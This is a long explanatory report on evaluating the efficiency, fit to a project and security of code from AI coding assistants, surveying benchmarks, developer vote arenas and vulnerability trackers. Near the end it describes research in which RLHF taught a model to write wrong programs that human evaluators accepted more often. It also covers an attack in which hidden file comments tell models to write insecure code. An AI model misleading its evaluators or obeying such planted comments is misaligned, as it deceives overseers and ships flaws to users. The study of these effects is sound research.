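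$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\, 0.001)}$$

Suppose an agent matches the human speed-up on 497 tasks but fails on one where the human made the code 1,000 times faster. That task adds 1,000 to the denominator, so the score is 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. An agent that achieved half the human speed-up on every task would score 0.5. Among eight agents on both leaderboards, the one using GPT-5 ranked seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues limited how much a single task could lower the score, six of the eight changed rank on SWE-fficiency.

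### What it means to fit a project

Fit is harder to define than speed, and examples help more than a formula would:

- *Helper functions.* A project may already have a function that looks up a user and locks the account after ten wrong passwords. A new login query could be parameterised and pass its tests, yet bypass the lock.
- *Library versions.* The parameterised query at the start of this report marks each value with a `?`, which Python's built-in SQLite module accepts. A common module for PostgreSQL, another database system, expects `%s`, so the same line fails. Versions of one language differ too: Python 3.9 has a `removeprefix` function for text and Python 3.8 does not.
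- *Conventions.* If a project stores prices in whole cents, a function that returns 19.99 instead of 1999 is wrong there, though it might be right elsewhere.
- *Threat assumptions.* As with the backup-script function in the previous section, the same code can be safe or dangerous depending on who controls its input.

Tests will catch the wrong placeholder because it crashes the program, but they will catch the bypassed lock only if somebody thought to test for it. A benchmark could instead compare the model's code with what the project's own programmers wrote. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) object in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that grading against a single reference solution penalises equally good alternatives.

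### One hash function, two verdicts

Security itself depends on context. This function computes a fingerprint of a text with SHA-256, a standard hash function with no known practical break:

```python
def fingerprint(text):
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Suppose a website uses SHA-256 for a cache, a store of saved results. The site files each finished page under the fingerprint of the request, so when the same request arrives again, the site can find the saved page instead of rebuilding it. SHA-256 is a good choice here, partly because it is fast.

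Now suppose the site stores `fingerprint(password)` for each user, and an attacker steals the database. The attacker can guess passwords, compute their fingerprints and look for matches, so a fast function is a weakness. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters. At 10 billion guesses a second, trying them all takes 21 seconds. A deliberately slow function made for passwords, such as Argon2, might limit the same attacker to 10,000 guesses a second, and the search would take about eight months. Identical passwords also have identical fingerprints, so each guess tests every account at once. Sites usually prevent this by mixing a different random value, called a salt, into each password.

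Both remedies would ruin the cache. A slow function would delay every request, and a fresh salt would give the same request a new fingerprint each time, so the site would never find its saved pages. Judging whether `fingerprint` is secure requires seeing the code that calls it. A training pair that always marks Argon2 as the better answer would train the model to make the wrong choice for caches.

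*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) classifies security as a preference with an objectively verifiable best answer, and efficiency as one without. Security has such an answer only once the code's use and likely attackers are specified.

### Asking developers at work

Developers know things about their projects that benchmarks leave out, so their judgments are worth collecting while they work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve coding tasks with one of seven models or no model. They recorded which suggestions the programmers accepted and how long each task took.

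Acceptance rate and task time gave opposite rankings of the two CodeLlama models. Programmers accepted 9% of completions from the smaller model and 5% from the larger one. Yet people who used the larger model, through completion or chat, finished a task 64 seconds sooner than people without an assistant, who took 400 seconds on average. People who used the smaller model took 10 seconds longer than those without an assistant. This evidence is suggestive at best, since neither the difference in acceptance nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant. The larger model's accepted completions stayed in the code more often, which supports GitHub's decision to count retained characters.

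Poor fit to the surrounding project may explain the low acceptance. The models did not receive the task description unless the programmer typed it in. This resembles ordinary work, where programmers often don't write down what they are trying to do. Of the programmers who commented on the larger CodeLlama's completions, 54% mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for the smaller model and 28% for GPT-3.5.

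Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a leaderboard from developers' votes in *Copilot Arena*. Their extension for a popular code editor shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The developer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 developers cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) ranked ten models from 4,731 votes by people who could run the programs of two anonymous models before voting. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of the pairs and agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, so the votes are reasonably repeatable.

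Both teams compared their rankings with other leaderboards by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other:

| Votes from | Correlation with test-based benchmarks | Correlation with coding votes on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | −0.15 to 0.10 (three benchmarks) | 0.62 |
| BigCodeArena | 0.43 (one benchmark) | 0.68 |

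Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, so its votes correlate more strongly with other votes than with test results. With ten or fewer models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and most of these correlations are lower.

Low agreement could also reflect differences in the tasks, so it doesn't show that voters ignore whether code works. Algorithm puzzles are common in test-based benchmarks but made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. Of 90 win rates between models, 28 changed substantially between votes on puzzles and votes on website and server code. Only 6 did between Python and other languages.

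### Ratings of agents and finished websites

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) collected star ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. The paper describes the differences in benchmark scores and user preference as weakly anti-correlated, but the seven pairs of numbers it prints give a correlation of about +0.3. Seven pairs are too few to establish whether the correlation is positive or negative. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, and those who left ratings tended to send more messages.

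Automatic scores in *WebCraftBench* (2026) matched people's votes on 168 of 197 pairs of web applications (85%), and most mismatches involved applications with similar scores. But six annotators had first reviewed the votes and corrected those they thought careless.

Agreement was lower on 6,858 votes from Code Arena, where users compare two working websites. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% when it also had a record of an agent using the site. A reward model trained on about 20,000 earlier votes reached 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

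### What moves votes besides quality

Response speed is one influence on whether developers accept code. The longer Copilot Arena took to show its two completions, the less likely developers were to accept either. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena both wait until both answers are ready before showing them, so the faster model gains no advantage within a pair. Ordinary assistants don't control for speed in this way. In RealHumanEval, the larger CodeLlama took about ten seconds to answer in chat, twice as long as the smaller CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, and drew the most complaints about delay. Programmers were also 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a completion they had requested as one that appeared unprompted.

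Preferences can favor shorter or longer code. Some programmers in RealHumanEval found long completions overwhelming. But Chi, Hsu and colleagues trained one model with a reward model that read only code, and another on records of the sites in use. The first model wrote longer programs, and its build failure rate was 7.2 percentage points higher.

Appearance matters most when people judge a finished page. In one BigCodeArena session, a user tested an event planner's form, then called the page boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on general chatbot answers in French and found that bold type and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently correlated with winning, after accounting for the model and other features of the answer. Those votes were not about code, and the correlation doesn't prove that either feature caused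 an answer to win.

Users also vote quickly. The median developer in Copilot Arena chose within 7 seconds, and 72% of the recorded sessions in which BigCodeArena users tried out a program lasted 30 seconds or less. In half a minute, a user can notice an ugly page or a broken button but will rarely discover that the page slows down with a million records or that its login form is open to injection.

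### One label for several properties

If 70% of voters prefer an attractive login page with an injection flaw to a plain page without one, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the attractive page 0.85 points higher. Its looks could have added 1.05 points and the flaw subtracted 0.2 because few voters noticed it, or its looks could have added 2.85 and the flaw subtracted 2 because voters cared about security but loved the design. The votes are the same in both cases, so a reward model can separate the two effects only if voters notice the flaw at all and its training data also includes pairs that differ in looks but not security, or the reverse.

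Scoring each quality separately avoids some of these problems. BigCodeArena let voters judge correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design separately, but not security. Themis includes security among its five criteria, but not fit to the project. With separate scores, a company can measure correctness with tests and efficiency with instruction counts, and have people judge readability. It can also see when one score rises while another falls, and reject any program that fails a security check, however much people like it.

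The cost is more than the extra labelling. Training usually needs a single number in the end, such as a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_{\text{correct}} + w_2 r_{\text{secure}} + w_3 r_{\text{efficient}} + w_4 r_{\text{fit}}$$

Somebody has to choose the weights, and developers may disagree about them. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys developers on how they trade readability against computing resources, with answers ranging from always favouring one to always favouring the other. Even a single developer would have to change the weights from one function to the next. SHA-256 scores higher on efficiency and Argon2 scores higher on security. Security should take priority for a stored password, but for the cache key Argon2 only adds delay.

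## How secure the code of current assistants is

In 2021, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks. The models behind today's assistants write working code far more often, and all have been through preference tuning, though it is unclear what that contributed to their security. How secure their code looks depends heavily on the request. For short functions, fewer than a third of the working programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable. For features that a human programmer had once written insecurely, more than half of the working programs were vulnerable, even from the highest-scoring model.

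### Short functions

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval's attack tests on code from models released between February 2024 and August 2026, without asking the models for secure code. The table shows how many of each model's programs worked but failed the attack tests. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in the study's text, and the others are derived from the differences it reports between models.

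| Model | Release | Works but vulnerable, share of all programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 30% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smaller) | July 2026 | about 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | about 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | about 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (smaller) | August 2026 | about 23% |

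OpenAI's models improved a great deal on this measure between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and then stopped improving. Google's flagship models hardly seem to have improved on it, partly because the share of their programs that work rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the working programs, the vulnerable share fell from about 44% to about 30%.

Some flaws, such as log injection, have hardly changed, although the averages don't show this. If a program copies a visitor's message into its log without removing line breaks, the visitor can add a line that looks like a genuine entry, such as a successful login by somebody else. Nearly all the working programs had this flaw on tasks where it could arise, regardless of which company made the model or how new it was.

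Newer models have also introduced flaws that older ones avoided. In one task, the models had to write a text search. Code from earlier models looked for the user's exact words, while code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treats the user's input as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. This makes the search more powerful, but an attacker can enter a pattern that takes so long to match that the program hangs. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 types of flaw that the researchers examined closely.

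The most widely quoted figures come from Veracode's tests, which also use short tasks. Veracode sells security testing and code-repair tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its benchmark has 80 tasks, each of which can be completed by a secure or an insecure method. The tasks cover four programming languages and four categories of flaw, according to the company's announcement of its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. In the report's first edition, summarised in Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), more than 100 models used the insecure method 45% of the time.

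Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average of 56% a year later. Of the 11 models in the July 2026 comparison, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, six scored between 50% and 53%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max scored lowest at 50%. The previous year's leader had scored 72%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026). In August 2026, Veracode put GPT-5.6 Sol two points above GPT-5.5, which would be about 70%.

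The 56% average is weak evidence for Veracode's conclusion that security has stalled, because it covers more than 100 models tested since the programme began, and a few much better new models would barely change it. The scores of the yearly leaders are more informative, and they also show no progress. However, Veracode tests only four categories of flaw, so the result depends a lot on which four it chose. On CWEval, which covers far more categories, newer models improved in many but not on log injection.

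Veracode's figures are also secure rates. The company reports that nearly 100% of the code has valid syntax, but not how much of it works.

Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. The gap was larger among OpenAI's GPT-5 models. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an article by a Veracode executive in Digitalisation World, gives 70% or more for the reasoning models and 52% for GPT-5-chat, which does not reason first. Coding models did no better than general-purpose ones (51% and 52%), and size made almost no difference. The programming language mattered far more, with averages of 63% in Python and 30% in Java. Veracode tested the models without the tools, filters and reviewers that surround them in a product such as Copilot.

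### Complete server programs

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether models can write a whole backend, the part of a website or app that runs on the company's server. It has 28 scenarios, each to be built in 14 different frameworks (toolkits for writing backends), for a total of 392 tasks. One scenario is an online calculator. A functional test sends it 3 + 4 − 2 and checks that it returns 5. The attack sends a command instead of a sum, and the command runs if the calculator evaluates its input as code without checking it first.

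The first round of *BaxBench* covered 11 models from early 2025. Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. The project's undated summary reports that the best model's programs were both secure and correct 38% of the time, and that security requirements made some programs stop working. These results are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. However, the method has an advantage over tests on single functions because it attacks a finished program from outside, as a real attacker would.

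### Features that a person once got wrong

The hardest of these benchmarks is SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built for "vibe coding", the practice of asking an agent for software and accepting the result with little review. They began with more than 20,000 occasions on which programmers had fixed a vulnerability in an open-source project, and turned 186 of them into tasks. They built each task in four steps:

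1. They went back to the version of the project just before the fix, when the feature worked but had the flaw.
2. An AI agent deleted the feature's code.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature that described what it should do and left out any mention of the security problem.
4. The researchers collected the project's own tests for the feature, plus the tests that programmers had added along with the fix.

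They then ran both sets of tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets, the flawed version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass everything. People also read the security tests and rewrote any that could be passed by only one solution when another would have been equally safe. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average.

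One task, taken from Django, a framework for building websites, was to write the function that checks a password at login. Password checks are deliberately slow, so the secure version does the same slow work even when an account has no usable password. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. The function gave the right answer, but an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames existed.

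Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each in three agents. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote working code most often, completing 57% of the tasks. Its solutions were both working and secure on 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of the working ones were vulnerable. Endor Labs, a software security company, has since run newer models on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes and publishes a leaderboard. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported its September results. The last column gives the share of working solutions that were vulnerable.

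| Model and agent | Tested by | Works | Works and secure | Working code with the flaw (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Cursor | Endor Labs | 91.1% | 22.9% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | Endor Labs | 87.2% | 23.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Endor Labs | 61.5% | 20.1% | 67% |
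| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Haynes | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, finished just behind Fable 5.1. The two rows for GPT-5.5 are for the same model in different agents, and the share of working solutions differs by 26 points, so any figure of this kind applies to a model in a particular agent.

Results are similar on a different benchmark for C and C++, languages in which memory errors are common. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) has 105 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 projects. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best combination of agent and model produced code that both worked and was secure for 23.8% of the tasks.

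### The Kabanov study

For *Capability Without Security* (2026), Ilya Kabanov of the research company The Weather Report tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the 200-task SusVibes benchmark. He ran each model in its maker's command-line agent. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, proposed and paid for the study. According to the report's acknowledgements, The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

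They produced working code for 83 to 95% of the tasks, up from 44 to 61% for the previous generation. Only 24 to 36% of the solutions both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was built around. (Checkmarx's download page gives the 24 to 36% as a share of the working code instead. Since nearly all the code works, that reading would lower the range only slightly, to somewhere between 20 and 34% of tasks.)

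Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* presents this as AI code becoming less safe, because the gap between the share of code that works and the share that works and is secure grew from 38 to 63 percentage points in one generation of Claude models. But the gap can grow simply because more code works. Between Claude 4 Sonnet and Fable 5.1 in the table above, it rose from 45 to 50 points, while the share of working code with the flaw fell from 79% to 57%. A developer who accepts one working solution is therefore less likely to get the flaw than before, but a company that sends an agent a hundred such requests and keeps everything that works ends up with slightly more features that have the flaw. The comparison is rough because the agents and benchmark versions differ.

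Kabanov also tried several ways of getting safer code from the same models:

- A one-line reminder to follow good security practice raised the secure-and-correct rate by 1 to 8 points, depending on the model.
- Turning reasoning up to the maximum brought no security gain in a small check, and halved the number of working solutions.
- Having the agent write a threat model first, meaning a list of likely attacks and the defences against them, raised the rate to between 43 and 49%.
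- Adding a security review after the code was written raised it further, to between 47 and 56%.

According to Checkmarx, the last two cost about 2 and 2.5 times as much as writing the code alone, whereas Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports four to five times as much. Checkmarx also calls the 43 to 49% "cumulative", which may mean that a task still counts if the agent solved it securely at an earlier step. If so, a single run with a threat model would do somewhat worse.

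Veracode and Kabanov tested different things, so their results for reasoning don't necessarily conflict. Veracode compared models that reason with models that don't, while Kabanov made models that already reason do it for longer.

In some of the failures Kabanov examined, the agent had named the exact defence in its threat model and then left it out of the code. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet the full list of flaw types in their benchmark and told it to pick the relevant ones before it started. It picked an average of seven per task, though the typical task had one, and it missed about a third of the right ones even in the tasks it went on to solve securely. With this step, the secure-and-correct rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, while the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. Telling the agent which flaw to avoid raised the secure-and-correct rate only to 15.1%, so a failure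 to recognise the danger explains only part of the poor results.

*SecureVibe* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks that both had completed, to see what a more secure agent does differently. Sol more often planned a defence against the relevant attack, wrote it into the code and tested it. This is a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways, but it fits the Kabanov result, in which planning and reviewing helped more than a general reminder.

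### Remembered fixes and selected tasks

The fixes behind SusVibes are public, so a model may have seen them during pretraining. Endor Labs found agents reproducing long comments from the original fix word for word, or citing the CVE number of a flaw that the request never mentioned. It removes confirmed cases from the score because a remembered fix is weak evidence of how the model would handle new code. In June 2026, Endor Labs reported that recall and scoring errors had inflated some of its early results, especially for Claude Opus 4.8. Kabanov tested the same model, so recall could also have raised those scores.

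The choice of tasks has the opposite effect, because every SusVibes task comes from a feature whose natural implementation has a flaw. Checkmarx acknowledges that the rate on everyday code is probably lower. A small test by Amplifying, which studies the choices that coding agents make, supports this. Amplifying asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) to build six common features, including login, file uploads and search, without giving any security instructions. It then ran 33 attacks on the finished code. The code withstood 92 to 96% of them in FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73 to 75% in Next.js, a JavaScript one.

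Neither agent limited the number of login attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords. Two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, reported no problems in any of the code, although the attacks exposed flaws. Twelve sessions are too few to rank the agents, but the test shows how much lower the failure rate can be when tasks aren't chosen for their difficulty.

DryRun, another company that sells code security tools, tested how flaws build up as an application grows. In March 2026 it had three agents each build two applications, a game and a web app, through a series of pull requests. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* gives the number of security issues that DryRun's scans found before and after:

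| Application | Before | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Web app | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

According to TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), DryRun emphasised that Claude left the most unresolved high-severity flaws. Each agent built each application only once, so differences of one or two issues could easily be due to chance. Codex's web app ended with one fewer issue than it started with.

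In both applications, all three agents left some sensitive operations open to unauthorised users. In the game, all three let the player's computer report the score and the balance, and the server accepted the values without checking them, so a player could send any number. An analyser can't find these flaws by searching for a dangerous function, because they don't involve one. To notice them, the agent has to consider who might be sending the request.

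### Vulnerabilities in published software

Benchmarks measure code that agents write under test conditions. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology started the Vibe Security Radar in May 2025 to find out what reaches real users. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody had been tracking publicly reported vulnerabilities in AI-written code.

The Radar starts from a published vulnerability and works backwards. Programmers usually store their code in Git, a system that records each set of changes as a commit. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed a given line. The Radar runs this command on the lines that a security fix replaced, which can identify the commit that introduced the flaw. It then checks that commit for signs that an AI tool wrote it, such as a bot's email address, a note naming Copilot as co-author or a tool's standard wording. AppSec Labs counts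 more than 15 such signatures.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 CVEs linked to eight AI tools, 43 of them of high or critical severity. One of the CVEs was in an application called MyTube, where someone who had not logged in could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey (a replacement for a password). The Radar traced that code to Claude Code. According to the dashboard, GPT-5.4 verified its recent entries, and the results may contain errors.

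The 78 came from 46,831 security advisories, but that 0.17% is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one there are no replaced lines to trace. Many developers also remove the signatures or paste code from a chatbot, which leaves none. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said the count was a lower bound. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, which seems to have relied heavily on AI. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of its more than 300 advisories.

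Even a complete count of the vulnerabilities caused by AI-written code would not show how risky that code is, because nobody knows how much of the world's code AI tools wrote. For example, AI-written code that caused 5% of new vulnerabilities would be safer per line than other code if it made up 10% of new code, but more dangerous if it made up 2%.

The monthly figures have the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the Radar found 6 new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Agents may have started writing less secure code over those three months, but people were also using them more, and the counts depend on when somebody discovers and publishes a flaw. The counts do show that flaws from AI tools get past whatever review they receive and into software that people use.

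### Compared with code that people write

None of these tests gave human programmers the same tasks under the same conditions, so a secure-and-correct rate of 37% can't by itself show that an assistant is worse than a person. Comparing the two on SusVibes is especially misleading, because Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks for which the original human code had failed the security tests. The original programmers therefore scored zero and Fable 5.1 did far better, but the benchmark leaves out all the features that people wrote securely at the first attempt, including any that an agent would have got wrong.

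In a Checkmarx survey of 2,350 developers and security managers, organisations where AI wrote 81 to 100% of the code shipped vulnerable code at 3.4 times the rate of those where it wrote 1 to 20%. Heavy users of AI may also release software faster, review it less or be younger companies with smaller security teams, and the survey can't separate these explanations from the quality of the code. The experiments by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues are better suited to this comparison, but they tested people with assistants built on models from before 2023, and their results conflict. A fair test of a 2026 agent would give experienced programmers the same requests and projects as the agent, with no warning about security, then run the same attacks on both sets of code.

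## Whether general preference tuning changes security

A direct test of general preference tuning would compare the code one model writes for the same programming tasks before and after the tuning. If the number of vulnerabilities differed by more than chance could explain, the tuning would be responsible.

Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, because they can't test the base versions. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on CWEval, but OpenAI added reasoning between the two and may also have changed the training data, the model's size and the tuning. Comparing successive generations of open models has the same problem. In tests by Mou and colleagues, the secure rate fell from 79% for Qwen1.5-7B-chat to 70% for Qwen2-7B-instruct, while the share of tasks solved on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, rose from 28% to 64%. These results don't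 show whether preference tuning contributed to either change.

### The same model before and after tuning

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, the 2024 paper that introduced SafeCoder. He, Vero and colleagues first tested four then-leading tuned models and found that they wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. They then gave six base models ordinary instruction tuning, without SafeCoder's security examples. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios. The researchers discarded programs that would not parse or compile, and used CodeQL to check the rest for the flaw that the scenario made likely.

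| Base model | Secure rate before | Secure rate after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 14.9% | 20.4% |
| StarCoder 3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 21.2% | 30.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |

The secure rate rose for all six models after tuning, by 2.8 to 9.6 points, but as He et al. stress, tuned models still frequently write insecure code, just as their pretrained versions do. The four models with the largest gains were also the four that improved on HumanEval, so security may have improved along with general programming skill, though six models are too few to establish this.

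This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. The three general-purpose models were fine-tuned on examples from real conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had been preference-tuned. Some effects of preference tuning may have carried over, but the experiment can't isolate them.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always help, either. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on CodeAlpaca, a public set of coding instructions and answers. The secure rate fell from 58.9% to 49.6% on the more complex CoV-Eval tasks but rose from 23.4% to 29.1% on CyberSecEval. The model's success rate at repairing vulnerable code fell from 43% to 6%. They warn that code data can compromise security if nobody has reviewed it rigorously. The fine-tuning technique may also matter. *Astraios* (2024) compares several techniques and reports that updating all of a model's weights,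 or using a popular shortcut called LoRA, led to insecure code less often than the alternatives did.

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested three base models alongside the tuned versions that the same developers had released. They were mainly studying an attack in which a comment hidden in a file tells the model to write insecure code. For comparison, they also gave each model 700 ordinary Python tasks. These are the shares of programs in which their detectors found at least one weakness of medium severity or worse:

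| Model | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4.7% | 3.0% (calculated) | −1.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 3.6% | −1.0 points |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 4.4% | 1.7% | −2.7 points |

All three differences favour the tuned model, but only Granite's is clearly larger than chance would produce. The rates are probably low because most ordinary tasks offer few chances to write a serious flaw. The prompts also differed, with the tuned models receiving their usual chat format and the base models receiving plain headings. A released "instruct" model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well as any preference tuning, so even a reliable difference would not show which stage caused it.

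With the malicious comments in place, the three base models wrote vulnerable programs 88 to 92% of the time, and their tuned versions did so 84 to 85% of the time. In these pairs, training a model to follow instructions did not make it more likely to follow a malicious comment, though it could easily have done so.

### The 92% figure

In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues collected 2,516 pairs of code, before and after a security fix, covering 2,422 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. They measured the probability that six models assigned to each version, rather than asking the models to write code, and reported a bias towards insecure code in about 92% of cases.

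The result depends on how they combined three measures. The first is the log-probability of the whole snippet, which adds up the model's log-probabilities for its *N* tokens:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The second, perplexity, uses the average per token instead of the total:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log P(x)\right)$$

Lower perplexity means the code is more predictable to the model. The third measure, entropy, captures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Melo and colleagues counted a pair as biased if at least one of the three measures favoured the flawed version. If the measures were independent and each favoured either version at random, 87.5% of pairs would count as biased.

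The flawed version had the higher log-probability in about 85% of the pairs, but the repaired version had the better perplexity in about 75%. The results differ because security fixes usually add code, and each extra token lowers the total log-probability. The repaired snippets were longer by 71 to 136 tokens on average, depending on the model. In one of the paper's examples, a flawed snippet has 187 tokens and a perplexity of 4.98, which gives a log-probability of about −300. If a repair added 71 tokens and lowered the perplexity to 4.5, the log-probability would fall to about −388, even though the repaired code would be more predictable per token.

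Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result, because the number of extra tokens barely correlated with which version won. This is weak evidence, because if most repairs are already long enough to lose, making them longer won't change the outcome. They also say that a model will generate the version with the higher total probability. But a model writes one token at a time, so the outcome depends on which token it picks where the two versions diverge, and it may write neither version.

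All six models were base models, which Melo and colleagues chose to see what pretraining had taught before later stages could alter it. The study therefore describes models before preference tuning and doesn't measure the effect of tuning. Repeating the measurements on tuned versions would be easy, since several are public, and would at least show whether the probabilities change.

### Training for programs that pass a quick check

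In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model before and after online reinforcement learning. They tested whether training on an imperfect judge's approval makes a model better at the task or only better at winning approval. One of their two tasks was programming.

The researchers first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm puzzles. They had no large set of human ratings to train a reward model on, so they based the reward on how evaluators had judged programs in a pilot study. Those evaluators relied mainly on writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model had passed, and 0 otherwise.

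This reward matched human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. A reward for passing *all* the tests, which is closer to what a user wants, had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

After training the model with PPO, the researchers hired ten students with Python experience to judge programs from both versions of the model. The students had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

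| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The second row covers only problems that both versions got wrong.) The share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of programs that were correct barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless. Nine of the ten made more mistakes than before, though with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

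The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests, while the starting model's passed 58%. The evaluator caught the starting model's error with the first test, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

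Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind the study and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the programming experiment, the training software cut every problem off after 384 tokens. About 30 to 35% of the problems were longer than that, so the model may have been missing information it needed. The software also limited answers to 384 tokens. That limit encourages dense code, which could explain why the model's programs became hard to read even if it had not learned to mislead.

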